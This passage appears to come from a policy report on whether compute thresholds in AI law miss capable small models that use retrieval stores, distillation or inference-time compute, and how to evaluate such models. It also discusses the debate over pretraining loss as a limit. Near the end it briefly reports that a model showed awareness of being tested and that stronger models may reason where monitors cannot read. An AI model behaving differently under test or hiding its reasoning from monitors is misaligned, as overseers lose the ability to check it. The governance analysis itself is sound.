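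The two open models in the comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both large, so these results are only indirect evidence about small models. They do show that short tasks are easier to catch up on than long attacks, which matches how small agents compare with frontier models in other fields. Many real networks are much less secure than Zero Energy. A small model with a good store of security documentation might do serious damage by exploiting publicly known weaknesses, and its operator could afford many attempts. A full run on a range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

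### Compared with a person and a search engine

Even if a small model with a store gives dangerous help, its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with a world without it, may be small. If the store contains only public text, the natural comparison is with a person who has a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own result that a model that needs a search tool to find hazardous information probably offers limited help, because a person could use the search tool directly. New York's exclusion for public information relies on similar reasoning.

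The argument works well for a single passage but is weaker when the difficulty lies in knowing what to search for, deciding which conflicting sources to believe, or connecting a detail in one paper to a problem in another. A person with a search engine can reach all the same pages and still fail, whereas a model may be able to select the relevant ones, combine them and explain the result at the reader's level. The study by Zhang and colleagues supports this reply, because its comparison group had the whole public internet and was still only about a quarter as accurate. The trial by Hong and colleagues weakens this reply, because most of that advantage disappeared when people had to do the work by hand.

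Neither trial separates the effect of retrieval from the effect of the model, and both used frontier models that already knew a lot of biology. Suppose a novice solves 5% of a set of problems with a search engine, 20% with a small model and a search engine, and 22% with a small model that searches a store by itself. The whole system adds 17 percentage points over the search engine alone, but 15 of them come from the model's ability to read and explain. The store adds only 2, because the novice could already find most of the relevant pages and paste them into the model. If real results looked like this, the law would have missed a risk, but mainly because small models had become good at reasoning.

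A store adds more when a person can't easily find or recognize the right pages, as in a field with an unfamiliar vocabulary, or when its contents aren't public. A firm's unpublished laboratory records might include the failed attempts and small adjustments that papers leave out, so a model could retrieve some knowledge that would otherwise be tacit. A search engine is the wrong comparison in that case, because it can't reach the records. Someone who stole them could read them without a model but might not understand them, and a model could make them usable by a much less skilled person.

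Storing facts outside the model can also reduce risk. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter dual-use knowledge out of the training data and put it in a database that only trusted users can access. This works only if outsiders can't get the same text elsewhere, so it is most effective for the private material that would otherwise add the most risk.

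Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes every model already available to download, each new release adds only a little risk, but many releases together could create a large danger without any single system appearing responsible. Comparing every system with the same fixed baseline, such as a person with a search engine and no AI, would show the accumulated change. It wouldn't show whether restricting the latest system would help, because a determined person could use the previous one.

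## How retrieval compares with other ways of needing less training compute

Search is only one reason small agents perform well. Many were also trained with the help of larger models and reinforcement learning, and used a lot of compute on each answer. These techniques and better training methods all weaken the link between training compute and capability, and would do so even without retrieval stores.

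### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities," as a commenter quotes the post in backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and some models used considerably less. (McCandlish was also the second author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that helped persuade regulators to use compute.)

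McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an outside evaluator, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

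The American state laws impose no duties for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so they don't cover most of the year's Claude models, including some of the most capable in the field. McCandlish acknowledged that this threshold can miss capable models, and Anthropic now proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

McCandlish didn't say which models were below the threshold. Commenters on LessWrong guessed that several Opus models were below it and the larger Mythos and Fable models were above it. The public also doesn't know how much compute each improvement saved, or whether Anthropic distilled any of the models that took less compute from models that took more. If it did, some of their capability came from compute that the state laws count toward a different model. METR has seen internal evidence on the pace of research at Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI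 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of what METR found informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Willison (2025) reported in March 2025 that, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but later models would be much bigger. They may well have been, but most of the 2026 models still used less than 10^26 FLOP.

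### The compute-equivalent gain

A search tool and a better training algorithm are hard to compare because they improve different scores. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the same quantity as the compute multiplier. It is the training compute a model would need to reach a score without some technique, divided by the training compute of a model that reaches it with the technique. Both models should use their training compute as efficiently as possible, since otherwise the technique gets credit for fixing a wasteful training run.

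Davidson and colleagues looked for published cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run.

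These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a gain depends on the test. Training a model to follow instructions improved its performance on a test of following instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. For retrieval, Davidson and colleagues found a gain equivalent to more than 43 times the compute on one text-prediction dataset and smaller gains on others. In the later experiments on exam questions, the gain was equivalent to 3 to 7 times the compute.

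### Better algorithms and data

Mixtures of experts, a better balance between parameters and training text, and cleaner data all let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Retrieval and distillation move work to somewhere a threshold doesn't count it, but these improvements remove the work, so a regulator couldn't make up for them by counting more kinds of compute.

Estimates of the yearly rate differ mainly because they measure different things. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, says effective compute doubles about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a forum post from May 2025, estimates a factor of about 4.5 a year once reinforcement learning and better data are included, but somewhat less than 3 for text prediction alone. The highest figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic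 progress might actually be 60× per year*, which looks at how fast the compute needed to match an existing score falls. One commenter calculated a factor of 16 to 26 from some of its data and thought the method overestimated progress. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can copy published methods and learn from better models' outputs.

Training efficiency inside leading companies is rumored to improve about tenfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how the companies calculate this rate and illustrates the method with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the new methods are about 3 times as efficient. If it tested the same methods on a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP, it might find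 them only 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to stay below a compute threshold.

### Compute spent elsewhere

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to the research organization Epoch AI. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that total training compute has since become a worse guide to capability, for three reasons. First, compute spent on reasoning training improves a model far more than the same amount spent on pretraining. Second, developers also use compute for distillation, synthetic data and reward models, and the rules often don't count this compute. Third, a deployed model's abilities depend on its tools, including web search. Retrieval comes under only the third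 issue, alongside coding environments and other software.

Distillation works partly because a large model's outputs carry more information than ordinary text. Text shows only which word came next, while a teacher model can also show the probability of every alternative, so the student learns that "sofa" would have been nearly as likely as "chair." Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations at about 10.

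If that gain held for much larger models, a student trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with nearly 10^26. It could stay below both the EU and American thresholds, unless the compute used to generate the teacher's private text pushed the EU total over the limit. Regulators might not notice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold. But students rarely outperform their teachers by much, so distillation mostly helps developers follow the frontier.

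### Reasoning training

In reasoning training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful lines of thought more likely. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that science test, and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that more pretraining with the same compute would have achieved almost nothing. (Part of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer.)

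Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this improvement either, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

But reasoning training counts toward the thresholds, so this gap may narrow. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. The returns may not last as this compute grows. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI spent about 10^26 FLOP on training Grok 4 after pretraining, without much apparent improvement.

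### Inference-time compute

A developer or user can also use more compute on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Training thresholds don't count this compute. Drawing on earlier work, Ord estimates that using ten times the inference-time compute improves performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, until scores level off. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute per answer. That would be far too expensive for a popular service, but someone with a few dangerous questions might be able to afford it.

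Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against public benchmark results during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, leading models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors fall within an older estimate of 10 to 100. Inference compute probably grows by less than either factor, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token.

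This exchange has limits, because scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied. Models with more training compute also did better at any given number of tokens. The benefit of extra tokens varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, one of which took nine times as much compute to train as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token helped the larger version about five times as much. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller version gained more. The data are sparse and mostly cover science and mathematics, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Still, the results are evidence against Ord's example of a thousandfold jump.

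Ord's other concern is that developers could use inference-time compute to train better models. A model works through a problem with long reasoning, a new version is trained to give the same answer without it, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its final network played at a professional level without searching ahead. No lab has shown that the method can greatly improve language models, but Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the text needed for this training much cheaper to produce. In the EU, the compute used to generate private text would at least count toward the training compute total.

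Search agents also rely on inference-time compute. An agent that makes hundreds of searches per question retrieves more facts, but it also does far more reasoning, so its score can't be credited to retrieval alone.

### The estimates together

| Route | Estimated gain in training compute | Conditions of measurement | Does a threshold count the compute used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 3–7×, once | Exam questions; dense models with simple retrieval (Fang and colleagues) | Probably not |
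| Better pretraining algorithms | About 2.8× a year | Text prediction (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) | Yes, but less is needed |
| All better algorithms and data | About 4.5× a year | One writer's judgment in May 2025 (*What's going on with AI progress and trends*) | Mostly |
| Distillation | About 10×, once | Several benchmarks, 2023 (Davidson and colleagues) | The student's training; in the EU, also the teacher's private text |
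| Reasoning training | About 10×, once | Science and competition mathematics; includes longer answers (Ruiloba Portilla) | Yes |
| Inference-time compute | 10× for 14–25 times as many tokens | GPQA Diamond at 70% (Ruiloba Portilla) | No |

Multiplying the gains in different rows quickly gives absurd results. Among the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, web browsing had a gain of at least 13, step-by-step reasoning 9, choosing the best of 100 solutions 26, and learning from a teacher about 10. Their product is more than 30,000. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a gain that large would imply the same performance as a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP, about 200 times the American threshold.

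Multiplying the gains together gives the wrong total, partly because each gain comes from a different test. Techniques can also overlap. If retrieval and longer reasoning each fix the same ten wrong answers, using both is no better than using one. In other cases they reinforce each other. On the curve that Fang and colleagues fitted to exam scores, retrieval with reranking was equivalent to about 3.6 times the compute for Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated attempts alone were equivalent to 2.1 times. The product of these gains is about 7.5, but the combination was equivalent to 11.1 times the compute, perhaps because each attempt used a different selection of passages.

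Gains also change with the amount of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Doubling both raises capability to 400. Under the usual assumption that capability equals A × T, doubling A alone would have raised it to 200.

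### Whether small models catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they compared a leading developer, whose training spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with one that always spends $1,000. The gap in loss between the two developers' models widens at first and then closes.

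The reason lies in the shape of the scaling curve. If the part of the loss that training can remove is k × C^(−α), where C is training compute and k and α are constants, the gap between a small and a large model is:

gap = k × (C_small^(−α) − C_large^(−α))

The gap can't exceed the first term, however much the leader spends. Better chips and algorithms raise C_small every year even on a fixed budget, so the first term shrinks towards zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments will eventually have to look beyond large-scale compute to data, algorithms and new research. They propose using the time before then to develop safety procedures with the biggest companies.

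A small gap in loss can still mean a large gap in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. From 2022 to early 2026, the models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by only about 0.022 a year, or less than 0.1 in total. Over the same period, OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 to models that could do long programming tasks, though reinforcement learning accounts for part of that. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times faster, which seems inconsistent with the idea that the leaders' advantages have already peaked. Gundlach and colleagues also allow that small differences may matter a lot in contests between adversaries, which would include cyberattack and defense.

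The strongest developers also benefit from these improvements, since they can add reasoning training, search tools and longer answers to a model that is better to begin with. They may even benefit more, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study that Gundlach also led. It estimates that frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient as they scaled up, while small developers gained far less, because major advances such as the transformer save more compute in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because runs were growing, which could partly explain the difference. A strict compute threshold would give them a reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

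This argument supports using compute to rank models more than it supports a fixed threshold. Epoch AI and Ord both expect the developers that use the most compute to keep producing the most capable models, so compute remains useful for identifying the leaders. But if efficiency improves 4.5-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 2.2 × 10^25 next year and 4.9 × 10^24 the year after. The last figure is below the EU threshold, and bigger models elsewhere don't make the capability less dangerous.

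### Retrieval's share

On exam questions, retrieval reduces the training compute needed by about as much as one or two years of better algorithms. If algorithms improve 4.5-fold a year, they deliver a 3- to 7-fold gain in 9 to 16 months. At 2.8-fold a year, they take 13 to 22 months. Algorithms then keep improving, whereas a developer gets most of the benefit of a store once. At the faster rate, algorithms alone would make up the 14-fold difference between the 8-billion-parameter model and today's models at the EU threshold in about 21 months, and the 139-fold difference at the American threshold in a little over three years. A store that provided a 3-fold gain would bring both dates forward by about nine months, if its gain fully multiplied with those from algorithms.

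Retrieval helps less with hard reasoning than reasoning training and longer answers do. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GPQA by about 4 points, while the other two methods together added 29 points between GPT-4o and o1 on the hardest part of the same test. Retrieval helps more than better training does with obscure facts, because a store can supply most of them, while better training has barely helped models of a given size recall more.

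Most of the weakening of compute thresholds would therefore happen even without retrieval. The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP would still be below it if the law counted every document store ever attached to them. Retrieval matters most in combination with the other changes. Better training keeps reducing the compute needed for reasoning but does little for obscure facts. Those facts therefore become a larger part of what a small model lacks, and they are what a document store is best at supplying.

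## How to evaluate a model together with its retrieval store

Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions without a retrieval store and 74.0% with one. A closed-book test, like a measure of training compute, describes only the model's weights. It can therefore badly understate what people can do with the model once they attach a store.

One open-book test isn't enough either, because its result holds only for the store used in the test. Fang and colleagues got scores between 55% and 85% from that same model on those same questions by changing which documents it could search. Anyone who adds documents after the test can make the score out of date without changing the model, and the evaluator won't see a new version number. That person may work for a different firm from the model's developer, or may have downloaded the weights.

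### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's instructions for testing advanced models are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that providers can also show compliance in other ways. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. A small model with a large retrieval store is therefore outside the chapter unless the Commission designates it under Annex XIII.

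For the models it covers, the Code takes more account of retrieval than the compute rules do. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but Samwald and colleagues want risk assessments to include the system architecture, the software others may build around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. A provider can easily foresee that customers will attach a search index, but not what will be in a private archive that a customer buys two years later.

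The Code also sets a standard for elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the rule and compares how eight developers apply it. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods, and these must match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include tools, fine-tuning, longer reasoning and scaffolding (the software that runs a model through many steps). The misuse requirement matters most for retrieval, because a closed-book test doesn't meet the standard if an attacker could plausibly connect the model to a store, even if the developer's own product has no search feature.

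After the first assessment, providers must keep running lighter tests at "trigger points" that they define and justify themselves. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these by time, training compute, user access, inference compute or "affordances," roughly what a model's tools and access allow it to do. A large addition to a retrieval store would fit under affordances. But if a provider defined its trigger points by training compute alone, adding documents would never trigger a test. Bad results from the lighter tests can lead to a full assessment. Providers must also review their whole risk framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate, such as when a model's capabilities have changed materially.

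Independent outside evaluators must also test the models, unless the provider can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Closed-book scores would be a poor basis for that comparison, because two models with equally low closed-book scores can differ greatly in how well they use retrieved text.

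### What governments and developers say about tools

California's SB 53 relies on frontier companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

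*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats access to external tools as one way to enhance a trained model. The aim is for evaluations to uncover everything people could use the model to achieve.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate key steps of an attack with and without access to a model. If the model has a retrieval store, this comparison measures their combined effect. To find out how much the store contributes, evaluators need a third group that has the model but not the store.

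Developers' published results often don't show what a model can do with a retrieval store. The Future of Life Institute found reports of flexible token limits in cyber tests and of repeated attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These measures allow a model more computation but give it no new information. Reflection ran its biology tests of Beam without any tools.

### Four test conditions

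A better evaluation would give a model the same questions under four conditions:

1. **Closed-book.** The model answers from its weights.
2. **Fixed specialist store.** The model searches a frozen collection of documents on the subject. The evaluator has checked that the collection contains the passages needed for every question.
3. **Passages supplied.** The evaluator puts those passages directly into the model's input, so it doesn't have to search.
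4. **Live search.** The model uses the open web.

Subject experts should choose the passages before anyone sees the model's answers. Lyu and colleagues chose theirs using the correct answers, which may have inflated the scores. The passages should also explain the relevant facts without stating the answer, or the third condition will only test whether the model can copy. The questions, time limits and number of attempts should be the same in every condition.

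Suppose an evaluator tests three small models on 200 difficult laboratory questions. All the scores here are hypothetical:

| Model | Closed-book | Fixed store | Passages supplied | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| C | 15% | 27% | 32% | 29% |

The closed-book test doesn't separate the models. The fixed store separates A from the others but not B from C, since a score near 30% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Supplying the passages shows a clear gap between B and C, and live search shows a smaller one.

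Subtracting the scores from one another divides the 200 questions into four parts:

| Share of questions | How to calculate it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | Closed-book | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Gained by using the store | Fixed store − closed-book | 55% | 15% | 12% |
| Lost through poor search | Passages supplied − fixed store | 8% | 48% | 5% |
| Wrong even with the passages | 100% − passages supplied | 22% | 22% | 68% |

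Model A mainly lacked facts, and the store supplied them. Model B lacked the same facts and can reason with them just as well, but its search usually fails to find them. Its higher score with live search supports this diagnosis, because a commercial search engine may make up for a weak retriever. Model C reasons poorly. It gets two-thirds of the questions wrong even when it is given everything it needs, so a better store would hardly help.

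B is the most worrying of the three for a regulator to overlook. It looks weak in the two tests a developer is most likely to run, but anyone who improved its search could bring it close to A.

The subtraction is approximate. Irrelevant passages can make a model do worse, so some differences may be negative. Supplying the passages also shows which facts matter, and a model working alone might never search for them. The third condition therefore shows roughly the best that search could achieve, and real systems will usually fall short of it. On a long task, where the facts needed depend on earlier results, the evaluator could supply the documents an expert used to complete it.

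### When a larger store needs a new test

The score with passages supplied stays valid when the store changes, because it doesn't depend on the store. It can also help predict what a larger store would do. Let C be the closed-book score, S the score with passages supplied, and h the hit rate, which is the share of questions for which the search finds the needed passages. Then, roughly:

score with a store ≈ h × S + (1 − h) × C

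In the example, model B scores 30% with the fixed store, so its hit rate is (30 − 15) / (78 − 15), or about 24%. If a new store or a better embedder raised the hit rate to 60%, the model's expected score would be 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 15, or about 53%. Model C could not score much above 32%, even if every search succeeded.

Suppose the evaluator has decided that a score of 50% calls for safeguards. Model A is already past that level. Model C can't reach it with any store and needs no new test until someone retrains it or gives it more time to reason. Model B would reach it at a hit rate of about 56%. The evaluator should therefore retest models that score high with passages supplied but low on the fixed store. For a model like B, that means repeating the full test when the hit rate approaches 56%, say at 45%.

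Checking the hit rate takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer anything. Software runs the 200 questions through the search and counts how often the right passages appear among the top results. The check is less reliable for a search agent, which writes its own queries and may find a passage on its fifth attempt, so the evaluator should also run the whole system on a sample of questions. The formula assumes that questions with successful searches are about as hard as the rest, so it can show when to test again but can't replace the test.

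The size of the store is a poor trigger for retesting. Doubling a large store of general web text may change very little, as Singh and colleagues found, while adding a few thousand unpublished laboratory records could change much more. New kinds of material and improvements to the search are better reasons to test again.

The question of who should run these tests is harder, because no single party has access to everything. A reasonable division would be:

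- The model's developer runs the closed-book and passages-supplied tests once for each version and gives the results to its customers.
- The store's owner checks the hit rate after major changes, since it may be the only party that can see the documents.
- An independent evaluator or government institute writes the questions, keeps them secret and repeats the full test when a trigger is reached.

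The store's owner can't run its check on secret questions, so the evaluator itself would need to send them through the owner's search system. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues already recognize the importance of cooperation between model providers and the firms that license, modify or build on their models, including agreements to share information about risk. But the Code's duties apply to the model's provider, not to a firm that only owns documents.

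If anyone can download a model, its developer may not know who has attached a retrieval store to it, or which store they used. A government institute could keep its own specialist store and test the strongest small models with it. An independent store is also useful for testing models that the public can't download, because a developer that chose the test store could pick one that made its model look harmless.

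### Costs, contamination and small developers

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three subjects, four conditions, two versions of the search software and three limits on reasoning make 72 test runs. With 200 questions and five attempts at each, those runs require 72,000 attempts. If each attempt cost a dollar, the total would be $72,000, about a seventh of the half-million dollars of chip time needed to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Collecting expert questions and passages would probably cost more.

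Evaluators could avoid most of these runs by starting with the passages-supplied condition. One run for each of the three subjects, with the most generous limit on reasoning, takes 3,000 attempts and needs no search software. A model that does badly there, as C does, is unlikely to become dangerous through retrieval alone, and the evaluator can stop. (A few models will need the full set of tests anyway, because they are dangerous without a store.)

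Nobody can exactly repeat a test that uses live search, because the web changes daily. The agent may also find a page that contains the benchmark's answers. Its queries go to the search company, which could expose secret questions or hazardous topics.

Evaluators can deal with some of this by saving every page the agent opens and checking them afterwards. Suppose model B got 116 of the 200 questions right with live search, but had opened pages with the answers to 12 of those 116. Without those 12 questions, its score is 104 out of 188, or 55% instead of 58%. The fixed store is still better for comparing models, because evaluators can remove such pages in advance. Live search is mainly useful for checking that the fixed store hasn't left out something important.

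The most serious objection is the burden on small developers. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said in a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. Many more firms could build retrieval-heavy small models, and most of those models will be harmless. The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and Samwald and colleagues mention exempting them from some reporting. But exempting small firms from a test makes little sense if the test exists to find dangerous small models. A shared set of questions and a publicly funded store would reduce each firm's costs without that exemption, though someone would have to secure the store because it would contain potentially hazardous documents.

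### Pretraining loss as a measure of capability

A single number that developers could measure before all this testing would be convenient. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using one such number, perplexity, to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

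Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. If a model reads T tokens and gives the token that actually comes next a probability of p, then:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. Its figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

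According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Pachocki argues that the measure reflects broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as ordinary benchmarks do. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also use it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare, loss doesn't translate directly into practical tests, it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's curve changes little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly in that time.

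Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3. 凤凰网 adds figures for two more models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

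| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

The second drawback is that developers can easily make a model's loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could change its training objective or the last stage of pretraining in ways that raise it but leave the finished product just as good. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which makes its loss on ordinary text infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might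 be hard to distinguish from legitimate design choices.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behavior fell as the base model got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it might be in a test. Kaplan also accepts that stronger base models may do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

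Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on loss, provided an independent party judges compliance, because they think any slowdown would help. Such a limit might not slow progress by much more than half. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capability scores of open reasoning models with the same perplexity rise about half as fast as those of the best open models, though this may not hold for closed models.

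Loss is also usually measured using only the base model's weights, so attaching a retrieval store doesn't change it. It may even be misleading for small models built for retrieval. Zhao and colleagues' models weren't trained to predict facts they could look up. On text full of names and dates, such a model has a higher loss than an ordinary one, although it may be more accurate once it has its database. A limit on loss would therefore favor the designs that a compute threshold already tends to miss.

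Measuring loss with the store attached would capture some of the difference, and RETRO showed in 2021 that this is possible. But the average hides gains on rare facts. Suppose one token in 1,000 states an obscure fact, and a store raises the model's probability for that token from 0.1% to 50%. The loss on that token falls by about 6.2, but the average falls by only 0.006. OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, by the estimate of Cotra and colleagues, so a change of 0.006 would look like about two weeks of ordinary progress. (OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

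The figure can also be too high. Near-copies of the test text in the store can exaggerate the improvement, as with RETRO, and experiments with the nearest-neighbor models showed that a lower loss with retrieval doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Like an open-book score, the figure would also go out of date whenever someone changed the documents.

A developer could reduce these problems by measuring loss on recent text twice, once without retrieval and once with a fixed store that excludes any documents overlapping with that text. Reporting the loss separately for names, numbers and technical terms would reveal gains on rare facts. A large difference between the two measurements would show, before reinforcement learning begins, that the base model uses retrieved text well, which would be a good reason to run the passages-supplied test early.

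## How compute thresholds could be changed

Open-book tests can reveal a dangerous small model only if someone is required to run them, and today who is required to usually depends on a compute threshold. In late 2026, politicians and AI companies in California and Washington are arguing about whether to change that threshold.

### California's two reviews

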